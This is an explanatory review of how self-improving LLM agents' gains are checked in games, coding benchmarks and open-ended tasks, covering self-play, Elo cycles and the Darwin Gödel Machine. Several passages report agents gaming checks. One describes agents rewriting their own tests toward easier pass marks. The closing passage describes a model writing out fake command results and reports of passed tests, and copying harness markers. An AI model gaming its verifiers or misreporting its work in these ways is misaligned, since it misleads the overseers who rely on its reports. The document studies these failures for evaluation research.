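# Self-improving LLM agents: how their gains are checked, from games and code to open-ended tasks

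## How an LLM agent improves itself, and what makes the gain checkable

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text one fragment, or token, at a time. By itself it keeps no lasting memory and cannot open files or run programs. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding software, called the harness or scaffold, that gives it information, runs the commands it writes and returns the results, so that it can work on a task over many steps. A self-improving agent changes part of itself based on its earlier attempts and keeps the change for later tasks. It may change its instructions, its memory, its code or the numerical weights of the network.

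The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the harness, which includes prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The harness determines what the model sees at each step, which tools it can call, what it keeps when a conversation grows long and when a task counts as finished (*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, 2026). *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites evaluations in which the same model used about ten times as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another, and in which the most common kind of failure depended more on the harness than on the model family.

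Researchers tried to build self-improving programs decades before language models existed, and the question of who judges the changes came up early. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s, revised its own problem-solving rules. Jürgen Schmidhuber objected in 1987 that it relied heavily on its user to interpret the output and remove unproductive rules. His Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would rewrite its code only after proving that the change would increase its expected future reward. Ren and colleagues describe both systems. Agents built on language models mostly run the changed version on some tasks and compare scores, without a proof or a person involved at every step. A claim of improvement is therefore only as reliable as that comparison.

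### One cycle of the loop

In an invented example, an agent repairs faulty programs, and its harness includes a page of instructions. It attempts 40 practice bugs and fixes 22. A test suite checks each repair by running the program and comparing the results with the expected ones. The test suite is the verifier, the general term for whatever determines whether an output counts as a success.

The same model then reads the records of the 18 failures. Shah and Kathrotia warn against drawing a lesson from any single record, because a mistyped command and a real design flaw can look alike in one record, and agents that add a rule after every failure end up with long, contradictory instructions. But the same problem recurs in seven of the 18, where the model had worked out the right fix and then ended the session before running a test. By Shah and Kathrotia's criterion, that is a fault of the harness.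 When the tools worked properly and every retry still got the logic wrong, they conclude that the model lacks the necessary knowledge and recommend that the loop propose no edit.

So the agent drafts a new line for its instructions: before finishing, run the program on the input that exposed the fault. The loop tests the edited version on the practice bugs, where the agent now fixes 27, and on a second set of twenty bugs not used in the diagnosis, where it fixes 12 instead of 11. Neither score dropped, so the loop keeps the line and starts the next round from the edited instructions. If the second score had dropped, the loop would have logged the edit and discarded it. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a working system of this design, in which a fixed model proposes small edits to its own harness and the evaluator stays the same.

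Shah and Kathrotia also define the goal of such a loop. Let h be the harness, x a task drawn from the whole population of tasks D, and R an outcome that equals 1 if the verifier accepts the agent's work on x and 0 if it does not. The goal is to find the h with the highest expected R over D, within a token budget and without doing worse on a validation set. But the loop runs on only forty bugs rather than all of D. The average R it raises on those forty is a proxy score for deployment performance, which is how well the agent will do on the bugs its users bring.

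Definitions differ on how much of the improvement must come from the agent itself. In many systems, a stronger, separate model writes the edits. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, allow outside teachers and graders so long as the loop runs without continuing human annotation or correction. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, set stricter conditions. They require that the agent's own experience drive the change, that the change last and alter later behaviour, and that the system have some means of exploring on its own initiative. The bug-fixing agent meets the first two conditions but barely meets the third, since a person picked the forty bugs. Gao and colleagues still include such cases as early forms on a scale that ends in full autonomy, which few if any systems have reached.

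The new line of instructions is a context update, which changes text around the model but not its weights. A weight update would train the model further, for instance on the agent's own successful repairs. Ren and colleagues describe changes to the harness as typically faster, easier to reverse and more tied to their context, and changes to the weights as slow and resource-intensive but stable across many tasks. Context updates are also easier to inspect, because an engineer can read an added rule, understand its purpose and delete it. Restoring an old copy of the weights is also easy, but nobody can read a weight update line by line, and it may shift behaviour on tasks that the loop never scored. To count as self-improvement, either kind of change has to outlast the task, which excludes notes that the agent makes while fixing one bug and loses afterwards.

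### What "verifiable" covers

Verifiability involves at least five questions, and a task can do well on one and badly on another. Researchers often treat it as a single yes-or-no property when they call a domain verifiable or non-verifiable.

One question is whether a correct answer exists at all. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (Bailey, 2025) calls a domain non-verifiable when people have no generally agreed measure of how close an opinion is to being correct or an outcome is to being the best available. Its examples are frameworks of justice, pollution, pandemic planning and food security. These involve trade-offs, opposing positions can both be legitimate, and more computing power does not provide an agreed measure.

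Lacking a standard of success is different from having one that takes years to apply. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) observes that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) distinguishes the two problems, explaining that with a delayed check the standard exists, but feedback comes too slowly or costs too much for rapid rounds of trial and correction. The distinction may make little practical difference to a loop that needs hundreds of rounds, but it matters to outsiders, who can at least go back later and see whether the agent was right.

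Checks also differ in how much work they take and how often they are wrong. A finished sudoku is easy to check, but checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Writing an answer key or test cases in advance can make checking easier. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, works through the example of a checker that gives the wrong verdict one time in four. Taking the majority verdict from three calls on the same wrong answer lowers the chance of accepting it from 1/4 to 5/32, or about 16%. Accepting the answer if any of the three calls approves it raises the chance to 37/64, or about 58%. The benefit of the majority rule depends on the three errors being independent, which repeated calls to one judge model (a language model used as a grader) do not guarantee.

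A check can run quickly, use few resources and give the same result every time, yet still miss an important error. In Lu's example, a function looks up an item in a list of three, alpha, beta and gamma, at positions 0, 1 and 2, and should return a default value for any other position. A proposed patch to a faulty version of the function handles positions that are too high but not negative ones. It passes all four tests, at positions 0, 2, 3 and 4, but at position −1 it returns gamma instead of the default. Re-running those tests would never expose the error, but checking all eight positions in the declared range, from −3 to 4, does. Most real programs accept far too many inputs to check them all.

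The bug-fixing agent can edit files, so it could also edit the tests used to check its work. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their tests along with their behaviour, and points out that such an agent can drift towards easier tests or lower pass marks while its own score still looks good. Shah and Kathrotia's remedy is to keep grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's workspace.

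Program repair with a locked and thorough test suite does well on all five, while policy advice does badly on nearly all. When there is no known answer, the agent has to judge for itself which of its responses is better. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) notes that if the agent judges wrongly, the user receives the worse response and the agent stores a false lesson for later tasks.

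### Verifier's law and where the research has gone

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that make training easier: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at the same time, the verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution, and solutions can be ranked rather than just passed or failed. He argues that a network trained under these conditions can take many steps and learn a lot from each.

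Wei's evidence is the record of AI benchmarks, the field's standard test sets. Nearly all the popular ones of the past ten years have the first four properties, and AI systems have solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei notes, a benchmark without those properties would have struggled to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. "Proportional" is also a figure of speech, since nobody has quantified verifiability. Wei's list also leaves out who controls the check, which matters much more for an agent that can rewrite its own tests than for a fixed benchmark. The law is best read as a well-motivated rule of thumb about how easily training can raise a score.

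Published research on self-play, in which a model learns by playing against copies of itself or setting tasks for them, fits the same pattern. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed self-play studies of language models by domain and found them concentrated in verifiable domains, with unverifiable ones little explored. It attributes the imbalance to verifier's law, and adds to Wei's account that self-play needs a verifier both to grade answers and to set the difficulty of the next task. A success rate near zero or near 100% means the tasks are too hard or too easy. Creative writing has no such success rate, so the tasks may swing between trivial and impossible. However, a count of papers shows where researchers chose to work, and it would look similar if self-play did tolerably well on open-ended tasks but the results were harder to publish.

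Bailey's paper presents Dialectica, a system whose agents discuss public problems and revise their own prompts. Its introduction describes the field as a spectrum. The spectrum starts with coding agents, which try a solution, analyse the failure and change their prompts or tools, and are scored on benchmarks. The next group is methods in which a model generates its own training data or learns from its successful reasoning, on tasks from question answering to negotiation. Self-play follows, with puzzles and strategy games such as *Diplomacy*, where researchers count points or wins. Self-referential agents, which rewrite their own logic or policies, come after that. Dialectica is meant for the far end, contested questions that can have several valid answers and have no score to measure success.

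Bailey's order is useful, but it does not run evenly from firm checks to loose ones because it sorts by mechanism and domain at once. Self-play comes later in the order than training methods that extend to negotiation, even though a win in a strategy game is at least as definite as a passed test. Self-referential agents are classified by what they rewrite, and some of them work on puzzles. The sharp change comes at the last step, which has no score.

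Surveys of the field mostly do not sort agents by how their gains are checked. Gao and colleagues sort them by what part of the agent changes, when it changes (during a task or between tasks), how it changes, and the field in which the agent is used. Ren and colleagues sort by the part that changes and the source of the signal behind the change. Yang and colleagues follow the stages of a model's development: acquiring data, selecting it, training on it and refining answers at the time of use, with automatic evaluation alongside. These schemes are good for comparing designs but less help in deciding whether to believe a result. For example, the bug-fixing agent and an agent that rewrites its instructions for giving advice on pandemics both change their context, between tasks, by reflecting on past attempts, so they differ mainly by field in Gao and colleagues' scheme. Yet the evidence that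 the first agent improved comes from a test suite, while the evidence for the second is somebody's opinion. Ren and colleagues come closest to this distinction when they discuss evaluation and separate measurement by metrics from measurement by judges.

### A correct output and a better agent

Even a perfect verifier can establish only that a particular patch is correct. It can't establish that the agent that wrote the patch is better than last week's version, because that claim is about tasks the agent hasn't seen yet.

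Sometimes only the output matters. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions to a problem, scores them and builds on the best. If it is asked for the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven unit hexagons, it only needs to find one good packing, even if it learns nothing useful for other problems. A claim of self-improvement also needs evidence that the agent does better on problems it hasn't practiced on. In the bug-fixing example, even if the tests judged every patch correctly, the new line of instructions may suit the forty practice bugs in particular, and one extra success in twenty on the second set could easily be luck.

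Lu separates three things that a single score tends to blur: the checker that accepts or rejects an output, the signal that decides which version of the agent to keep, and the objective in deployment. The signal can fail even when the checker works perfectly. In a simple example, one task is drawn at random from a hundred and hidden from the agent, which then submits a hundred versions of itself in turn. Version 1 can solve only task 1, version 2 only task 2, and so on. Each version has a one-in-a-hundred chance of passing, but a loop that keeps testing until one passes is certain to find a winner, even though that version still solves only one task, like all the others. Hiding the task doesn't prevent this, because the loop tests against it repeatedly.

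A proxy score can also fail to track the agent's performance in deployment. If the score shows a gain every time while real performance falls, collecting more scores only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. Lu's formal rule for accepting a new version therefore includes an allowance for the mismatch between test and use, and the size of that allowance has to come from evidence outside the loop.

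Testing the agent itself requires a different set-up from testing its outputs. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) describes one for agents that learn from a stream of tasks, including online shopping and website navigation. The experimenters set aside a fixed group of tasks before the stream began. At intervals, they froze the agent's memory, skills and harness and ran it once on each reserved task. They used nothing from those runs in later updates. Only one method used a validation set to choose between versions, and they kept the reserved tasks out of that set too. Agents that could repair the failures they had met had trouble applying what they had learned to other tasks.

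## Games: improvement measured by wins and scores

Games make it easy to compare an old version of an agent with a new one. The game engine determines who won by applying the same rules every time, so an agent can play thousands of games without anyone marking the results. But a win is evidence only of how the agent performs against that opponent or on that puzzle, so a claim of improvement depends heavily on the choice of opponents and baselines.

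### From a finished game to a changed agent

In reinforcement learning, a training program adjusts a model's weights using rewards rather than correct answers. To learn a game this way, an agent plays it, writing out some reasoning and a move at each turn. The game engine applies the moves and returns a reward at the end, often +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The training program divides the credit or blame among the moves, then adjusts the weights so that the agent becomes more likely to produce the text it wrote for credited moves and less likely to produce the text it wrote for blamed ones.

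Dividing credit among the moves in a game is difficult because the whole game receives a single reward. A common method compares each game's reward with the average for its group. *Alpha-Kitten* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) gives the example of an agent that wins ten of 16 games, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.97, so each win earns a credit of (1 − 0.25)/0.97, or about 0.8, and each loss (−1 − 0.25)/0.97, or about −1.3. Every move receives its game's credit, so the method also rewards blunders in games the agent won. An alternative is to train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the chance of winning from each position, and to credit each move with the change in that estimate.

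*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on four tasks that have no opponent. In Sokoban the model pushes boxes onto targets, in Frozen Lake it crosses slippery ice, in WebShop it shops online, and in Bandit it chooses between two slot-machine arms with names such as Dragon and Phoenix. One arm always gives a reward of 0.15, while the other gives 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, which is better on average. Most of the experiments used a small model, with half a billion parameters, that made 16 attempts from each starting position before an update.

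On Bandit and Sokoban the success rate rose and then collapsed. Before training, the model offered varied guesses about what the names Dragon and Phoenix might imply. After 150 steps it wrote nearly the same sentence every time, saying it would pick Dragon without giving a reason. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. Training stalls at that point partly because each update depends on how the attempts' rewards differ from the group average. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, there is no difference to learn from. In one Frozen Lake run the spread of rewards dropped at step 40, fifty steps before the average reward collapsed. Training on only the 75% of starting positions with the most varied outcomes delayed the collapse in Frozen Lake from step 100 to step 140, and keeping only half prevented it.

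The trained model solved 20.7% of the Sokoban puzzles and 21.5% of the Frozen Lake ones. GPT-4o, a far larger model with no training on either task, solved 27.7% and 26.6%. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to imitate solutions that a search program had found, and it solved 74.6% of the Sokoban puzzles and 23% of the Frozen Lake ones. The low Sokoban score is therefore due more to the limits of learning from rewards in this set-up than to the difficulty of the puzzles.

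A solved puzzle is also weak evidence of sound reasoning. In one Sokoban game, the model misdescribed the board in its written reasoning but pushed the box onto its target and still earned the reward. A version trained to give moves without reasoning did about as well on Sokoban, at 20.7%. The follow-up *RAGEN-2* (2026) measures how much the reasoning depends on the puzzle by trying to match each piece of reasoning to the puzzle that prompted it. When the reasoning has turned into a template, the match among 64 puzzles is correct only about 1.6% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance.

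### Playing against oneself

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a three-card game called Kuhn poker, and a simple trading negotiation. All three games are zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. The same model plays both sides, so its opponent improves whenever it does.

Moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, so the training program keeps a running average b of the rewards for each game and playing position. It then subtracts b from the reward R, so the credit for a result is R − b. If the first player has recently averaged +0.3 and the second −0.3, a win (R = 1) gives the first player a credit of 0.7 and the second a credit of 1.3. When Liu and colleagues removed these averages, the models stopped writing out their reasoning within about 200 training steps, and their maths score fell from 35% to 12%.

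The model's win rate against itself doesn't show whether it improved. It played the version from 16 steps earlier and won 52.3% of games at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. A model that had learned nothing would have had similar win rates. The win rate against an outside opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, is a better measure, and it rose from 12.5% before training to 67.4% at step 400. In another table in the same paper, however, the win rate against Gemini over the same three games rose from 18.2% to only 47.1%, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

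The starting point was also very low. It was a base model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, and it won less often at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker than a player choosing moves at random. Its early games lasted 1.7 moves on average, while a win at tic-tac-toe takes at least five, so part of the gain probably came from learning to give legal moves in a readable form. The instruction-trained version of the model, with none of this self-play, averaged 49.1% on the three games, slightly above the self-play model. Over six games, three of them new to the self-play model, the self-play model averaged 59.5% and the instruction-trained version 57.6%.

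### Ratings, circles and outside opponents

When many agents play one another, researchers often summarise the results as Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 200 points corresponds to an expected score of 0.76. After a game in which A scores S_A, the new rating is R_A + K(S_A − E_A), where K sets the size of the adjustment. Because each player has a single rating, the formula implies that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A will tend to beat C even more often.

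That assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the first version of an agent plays rock 80% of the time and each of the other moves 10%. Training against it produces a second version that favours paper in the same proportions, then a third that favours scissors, and a fourth that favours rock again. Each version wins 66% of rounds against the one before, draws 17% and loses 17%, for a score of 0.745, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of about 186 points. If each version's rating comes only from matches with its predecessor, the rating rises by about 5,600 points over thirty updates, even though the thirty-first version plays exactly as the first did.

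A better measure for such a small game is exploitability, which *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) uses as a training reward. It is zero only when the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could gain by changing strategy alone. For a single strategy in rock-paper-scissors, it is how much an opponent who knew the strategy could win per round on average. It is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 for every version of the agent, and zero for a player who picks each of the three moves at random with equal probability.

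In larger games the best reply is harder to calculate, so testers have to use fixed outside opponents instead. One opponent is not enough, because against one that always plays scissors, the agent's results would rise and fall as it cycled through its strategies, and a tester who looked at the right moment would see a large gain. With three opponents, one for each move, every version of the agent has the same worst result, a loss of 0.7 per round. An even mixture of moves would raise that to zero. The average over the three opponents is zero in both cases, so it would not show the improvement.

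Circles also occur in games that involve more skill. Ananda Kumar trained small neural networks, not language models, to play the card game Exploding Kittens. Of the trios drawn from the top 20 agents, 15% formed a circle in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. In a tournament of fifty, the agent that won the most games ranked eighth by number of opponents beaten. Agents trained partly against fixed outsiders were the hardest for outsiders to beat, but they finished 17.7th on average in a play-off among 20 trained agents. An agent can therefore do well against outsiders and badly against other trained agents, so a claim of improvement needs to specify the opponents.

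Training against only one fixed opponent can also raise a model's win rate without improving its general reasoning. A SPIRAL model that practised only against a lighter version of Gemini went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, while its average score on general reasoning tests ended slightly lower than it began. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit its opponent's habits, which a poker player who adapts would have changed. Testing against several outside opponents makes it less likely that a gain comes from exploiting one opponent's habits. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) reports that self-play raised an agent's average win rate against four outside opponents by about 30%, and that the agent won 54.76% of its games against GPT-4.

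Games for more than two players need a different baseline for win rates. With seven equally good players and no draws, each would win about 14% of the time, so a 30% win rate would be strong in the seven-player game *Diplomacy* and poor in a two-player game. The agent Richelieu (2024) plays *Diplomacy* against copies of itself and stores the experience in memory, and the agents in *Agents of Change* (2025) rewrite their own prompts and code for playing *Catan*. Both rely on context updates.

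### Practising under easy rules and testing under strict ones

*S³Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can improve at seven text games without being told how well they are doing. The agent practises under lenient conditions and scores each of its own moves. The game engine also scores the moves, but the agent never receives those scores. At intervals, the agent plays test games under stricter conditions with different random seeds, and nothing from these tests enters its memory or training data.

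The experiment compares three ways of using the practice games. The agent can receive the raw game history in its prompt, receive a summary it wrote itself, or be trained further on the games, which updates its weights. Shi and colleagues tried the first two with seven commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model played 30 practice games and took a three-game test after every third practice game.

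| Game | Practice | Test | Models doing better with summaries / raw history / tied | Moves where agent and engine agree on whether it scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess variant (predicting where pieces will be) | 12 pieces | 22 pieces | 3 / 3 / 1 | 49.6% |
| Minesweeper | Two extra lives | First mine ends the game | 3 / 4 / 0 | 82.0% |
| Nullify (combining numbers to reach zero) | Expressions built in 3–7 steps | Expressions built in 5–10 steps | 4 / 2 / 1 | 82.7% |
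| Plants vs. Zombies | 3×7 field | 5×6 field | 3 / 4 / 0 | 88.1% |
| Snake | Collisions ignored | Collisions end the game | 3 / 4 / 0 | 87.9% |
| Tetris | 10×10 board | 8×8 board | 5 / 1 / 1 | 84.6% |
| Trust Evolution (cooperating or cheating repeatedly) | Mostly easier opponents | All opponents equally likely | 4 / 3 / 0 | 66.5% |

Neither form of memory was better overall. Summaries did better in 25 of the 49 pairings of model and game, raw history did better in 21, and three were ties. Shi and colleagues argue that summaries help when a short rule captures the lesson, as in Tetris, and hurt when success depends on the exact state of the board. In Plants vs. Zombies, GPT-5.5 averaged 44.0 with raw history and 33.5 with summaries. Its summary recommended early defence and covering threatened lanes, which is sensible but too general to show where to put a plant on a particular turn. The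 chess variant fits the explanation less well. Summaries raised GPT-5.5's average from 0.017 to 0.533, but Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.547 with raw history and only 0.208 with summaries.

These comparisons are very noisy because each test had only three games. The main measure of improvement adds up how far the score rose above its starting level and leaves out any drop below it. The measure can never be negative, so random variation alone would produce some apparent improvement, and a starting score that was low by chance would produce more. A control run with the same tests but no stored experience would show how much of the gain comes from chance.

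To test weight updates, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model, on its own practice games and tested it after each of 19 rounds. Its Trust Evolution score rose from 0 to a peak of 30 and averaged 8.7 after training. Its scores in Minesweeper, Nullify and Tetris stayed at zero. Its Snake score reached 1 in three rounds but fell back to zero, and its score in the chess variant rose to 0.07 only in the last round. In Plants vs. Zombies, the untrained model scored 23, while all 19 trained versions scored exactly 6. This is negative transfer, where training on some experience makes performance worse. Because the 19 scores were identical, the drop looks more like the result of a fixed pattern of poor play than chance.

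Shi and colleagues then compared the agents' scores for their own moves with the engine's scores, over 116,117 moves. The agreement rates in the table overstate how well the agents predict rewards, because most moves earn nothing and an agent that always expected nothing would often be right. On the chess variant, agreement was close to 50%, and for 36.5% of moves the agent expected a reward that it did not get. In Plants vs. Zombies, the agents usually knew whether a move had scored but badly misjudged the amount.

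Better self-judgement did not lead to better play either. The correlation between an agent's accuracy over a stretch of practice and its gain at the next test was −0.01. Noise in the three-game tests would hide a weak relationship, but a strong one should have been visible. Shi and colleagues conclude that, besides recognising a good move, the agent has to turn the lesson into a rule it can apply in a new position.

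### People and agents over repeated play

*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) compared four self-improving agents with people learning the same three games: Four in a Row, Othello on a six-by-six board, and CircleCat, in which the player places walls to stop a cat from reaching the edge. Thirty-two graduate students each played at least 11 full games of one of the three. Each agent played 128 games of every kind.

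Win rates showed almost no improvement between the first ten and last ten matches. The median human win rate rose from 0% to 10% in Four in a Row and stayed at 0% in Othello and 20% in CircleCat. Three of the four agents won no matches in either window, and the fourth's win rate fell from 10% to 0% in two of the games and stayed at 0% in the third. The opponents were so strong that a player could improve a good deal without winning more often.

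Guo and colleagues therefore measured the quality of individual moves. Each game has a kind of move that tempts beginners, such as flipping the most discs in Othello. A search program or solver scores all the legal moves and picks out positions where the tempting move is clearly worse than the best one. The researchers then measure how often the player finds a better move than the tempting one in those positions. Other measures track skills specific to one game, such as cutting off the cat's escape routes.

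The human players improved on most of these measures. In Four in a Row, all 12 agreed with the solver more often by the end, and in CircleCat all nine got better at reducing the cat's exits. If nothing had changed, each player would have had about an even chance of seeming to improve, so 12 out of 12 would be very unlikely. In Othello, seven of 11 got better at keeping their options open, which could easily be chance. The agents' gains were irregular and often disappeared in later games.

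The agents' notes improved more than their play. One agent had already noted that it should close off exits shared by several escape routes, but in its fiftieth game of CircleCat it waited to do so until the cat was beside the top edge, and lost. It added to its notes, but in the next game the cat escaped through the same cell. In Four in a Row, the same agent announced a winning move after miscalculating which pieces would line up. Guo and colleagues' results concern agents that learn through written strategies and memory, since they did not test agents that update their weights on the game itself.

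### Whether the gains carry over to other reasoning

Game engines check results easily and reliably, and if playing games taught general reasoning, those checks could help in subjects that have no such check. The best-known evidence that it does comes from SPIRAL, where self-play on three games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight maths and general reasoning tests from 34.0 to 44.5. Repeated runs gave similar results. Training the model to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model raised the average only to 39.7. Training it directly on maths problems raised the average to 46.0, so self-play did nearly as well without any maths in the training data.

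Liu and colleagues' explanation is that games teach habits such as working through cases one by one. They had GPT-4.1 label reasoning patterns and found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the game records and 71% of the maths solutions late in training. Similar frequencies do not show that the habit in maths came from the games, and a model could pick it up from any training that rewards careful reasoning.

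In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a useful control by training the same base model, which averaged 45.5 on their 13 tests, to imitate a larger model. Training on records of the larger model playing SPIRAL's three games raised the average to 60.6, while training on the same amount of its reasoning about subjects other than games raised it to 60.8. Records from a wider set of newly generated games raised it to 62.5, and adding self-play after that raised it to 64.9. Most of the improvement from imitation therefore did not require games. Because this comparison tests games only as material to imitate, it doesn't show whether SPIRAL's self-play would beat an equal amount of reinforcement learning on other subjects.

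How much carries over also depends on the model's earlier training. SPIRAL's gains of about ten points came from base models, while the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.0 points and a model already trained for reasoning gained 1.4. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern with another method of learning from games. Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate on games it had not trained on rose from 15% to 45%, and its maths score rose from 24.1 to 36.6, but Qwen3-8B had little room to improve at maths when it was allowed to reason at length before answering. Some of the gain in base models may therefore come from abilities that ordinary later training would also have brought out.

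## Programs and proofs: improvement measured by tests and proof checkers

A coding agent is itself a program, so improving at programming, unlike improving at Sokoban or poker, may also make it better at rewriting itself. Programmers also routinely write tests for their software, which provide a ready-made verifier.

Researchers mostly measure the gains of self-rewriting agents on two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. SWE-bench uses real issues (problem reports) from open-source Python projects. The agent receives an issue and the project's code, and must edit the right files so that the project's tests pass. Many researchers use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers judged solvable. Polyglot has 225 smaller exercises in six programming languages, and the agent usually writes each solution in a single file.

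### How the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites itself

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmark tests to check whether a change helps, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires a proof. The system, DGM, starts with one simple coding agent built on a language model whose weights never change. The agent has tools for running shell commands and for viewing and overwriting whole files. Over 80 rounds, DGM builds an archive of modified agents descended from this one.

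Each round begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. An agent that solves a share α of its test tasks and already has n working children receives the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

and its chance of selection is proportional to w. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children has a weight of 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children has a weight of 0.27, so the DGM is more than twice as likely to choose it. Weak agents keep a small chance too, in case a poor version leads to a good one later.

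In a typical round, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as an issue. The parent then edits its own code to resolve the issue, as it would for any other project, and the edited version is the child.

The child attempts ten benchmark tasks and, if it can still edit code, fifty more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140. The DGM keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. Scores affect only how often an agent becomes a parent. In the SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. The agent cannot change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive.

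The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. It could view selected lines of a file and replace an exact piece of text, and it tried again when an attempt produced no patch or changed only test files. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used in the run, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. It is normal for a gain to shrink somewhat when the best agent is chosen on a small set of tasks. The SWE-bench gain was not checked on the full benchmark, and the 200 tasks come from only three projects, with 153 from the web framework Django.

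### What the controls and transfer tests support

Zhang and colleagues tested three variants of the DGM to find out which parts mattered. When the original agent made all the edits, so that improved agents never edited themselves, the best SWE-bench score was 39.0%. When the DGM kept only the latest working agent and no archive, the best score was 23.0%. When it always chose the highest scorer as parent, the best score was 39.7%. The corresponding Polyglot scores were 28.0%, 14.0% and 30.0%. Three repeats of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is probably not due to chance. The SWE-bench comparison is less certain, since a full run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while a run without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000.

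The improved agent also outperformed the original when both ran on models other than the one used during the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the improved one scored 59.5%. The agent that the DGM developed on Polyglot gained only 1.3 and 1.2 points when run on two Claude models. Each gain is about three exercises out of 225, too few to support the paper's claim that the Polyglot improvements carry over between models. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent developed on Polyglot itself.

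The DGM's design assumes that a better coding agent will also make better edits to itself. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) examines these edits using the DGM's public logs. When the DGM bases an edit on a failed task, it picks that task at random from the parent's failures, so the other failures serve as a comparison group. If a parent failed 20 tasks and its child solves three of them, the chosen task has a 15% probability of being one of the three by chance. Over 145 edits, the child solved the chosen task 12 times, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. If seeing a failure had raised the chance of fixing it by eight percentage points, the test would probably have detected it.

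A typical edit in the SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) fixed about seven tasks and broke about six. A simulation replaced these edits with ones that were good or bad at random and had an average effect of zero. Under the DGM's own selection rules, the best agent in the median simulated run scored 51%, close to the 50% that the real DGM reached. The DGM's improvement may still be real, since selection can accumulate good edits that arise by chance, as evolution does. But the result weakens the idea that the agent improves by understanding its mistakes. Comparing how often edits fix the chosen task and other tasks would not detect an edit that removed a cause common to all the failures, because it would fix both equally often.

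He also offers a different explanation for the benefit of self-modification, which may come largely from having more working agents to choose from. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced a working agent when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the original agent did all the editing. The original agent's success rate fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second, as the code it was editing became less like its own. Better agents' edits did not raise scores by more than other agents' edits did.

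An edit may fix the failure that prompted it but still make the agent worse overall. In one of He's experiments, a small model rewrote its instructions after seeing a question it had got wrong and the correct answer. The new instructions fixed that question 52% of the time and the model's other failed questions 27% of the time, but the overall score fell by 19 points. Many of the rewrites dropped or altered a line about keeping answers short and in the right format. In a later experiment, the model could not edit the format rules, and the average loss on unseen questions was at most one point.

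### A version that removed the evidence

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the DGM to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind their agent. In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its supposed result as ordinary text, including reports of passed tests, without running anything. To detect this, they had the harness put special markers around the record of each real command. The model often copied these markers when it faked a command, so a detector searched its text for them.

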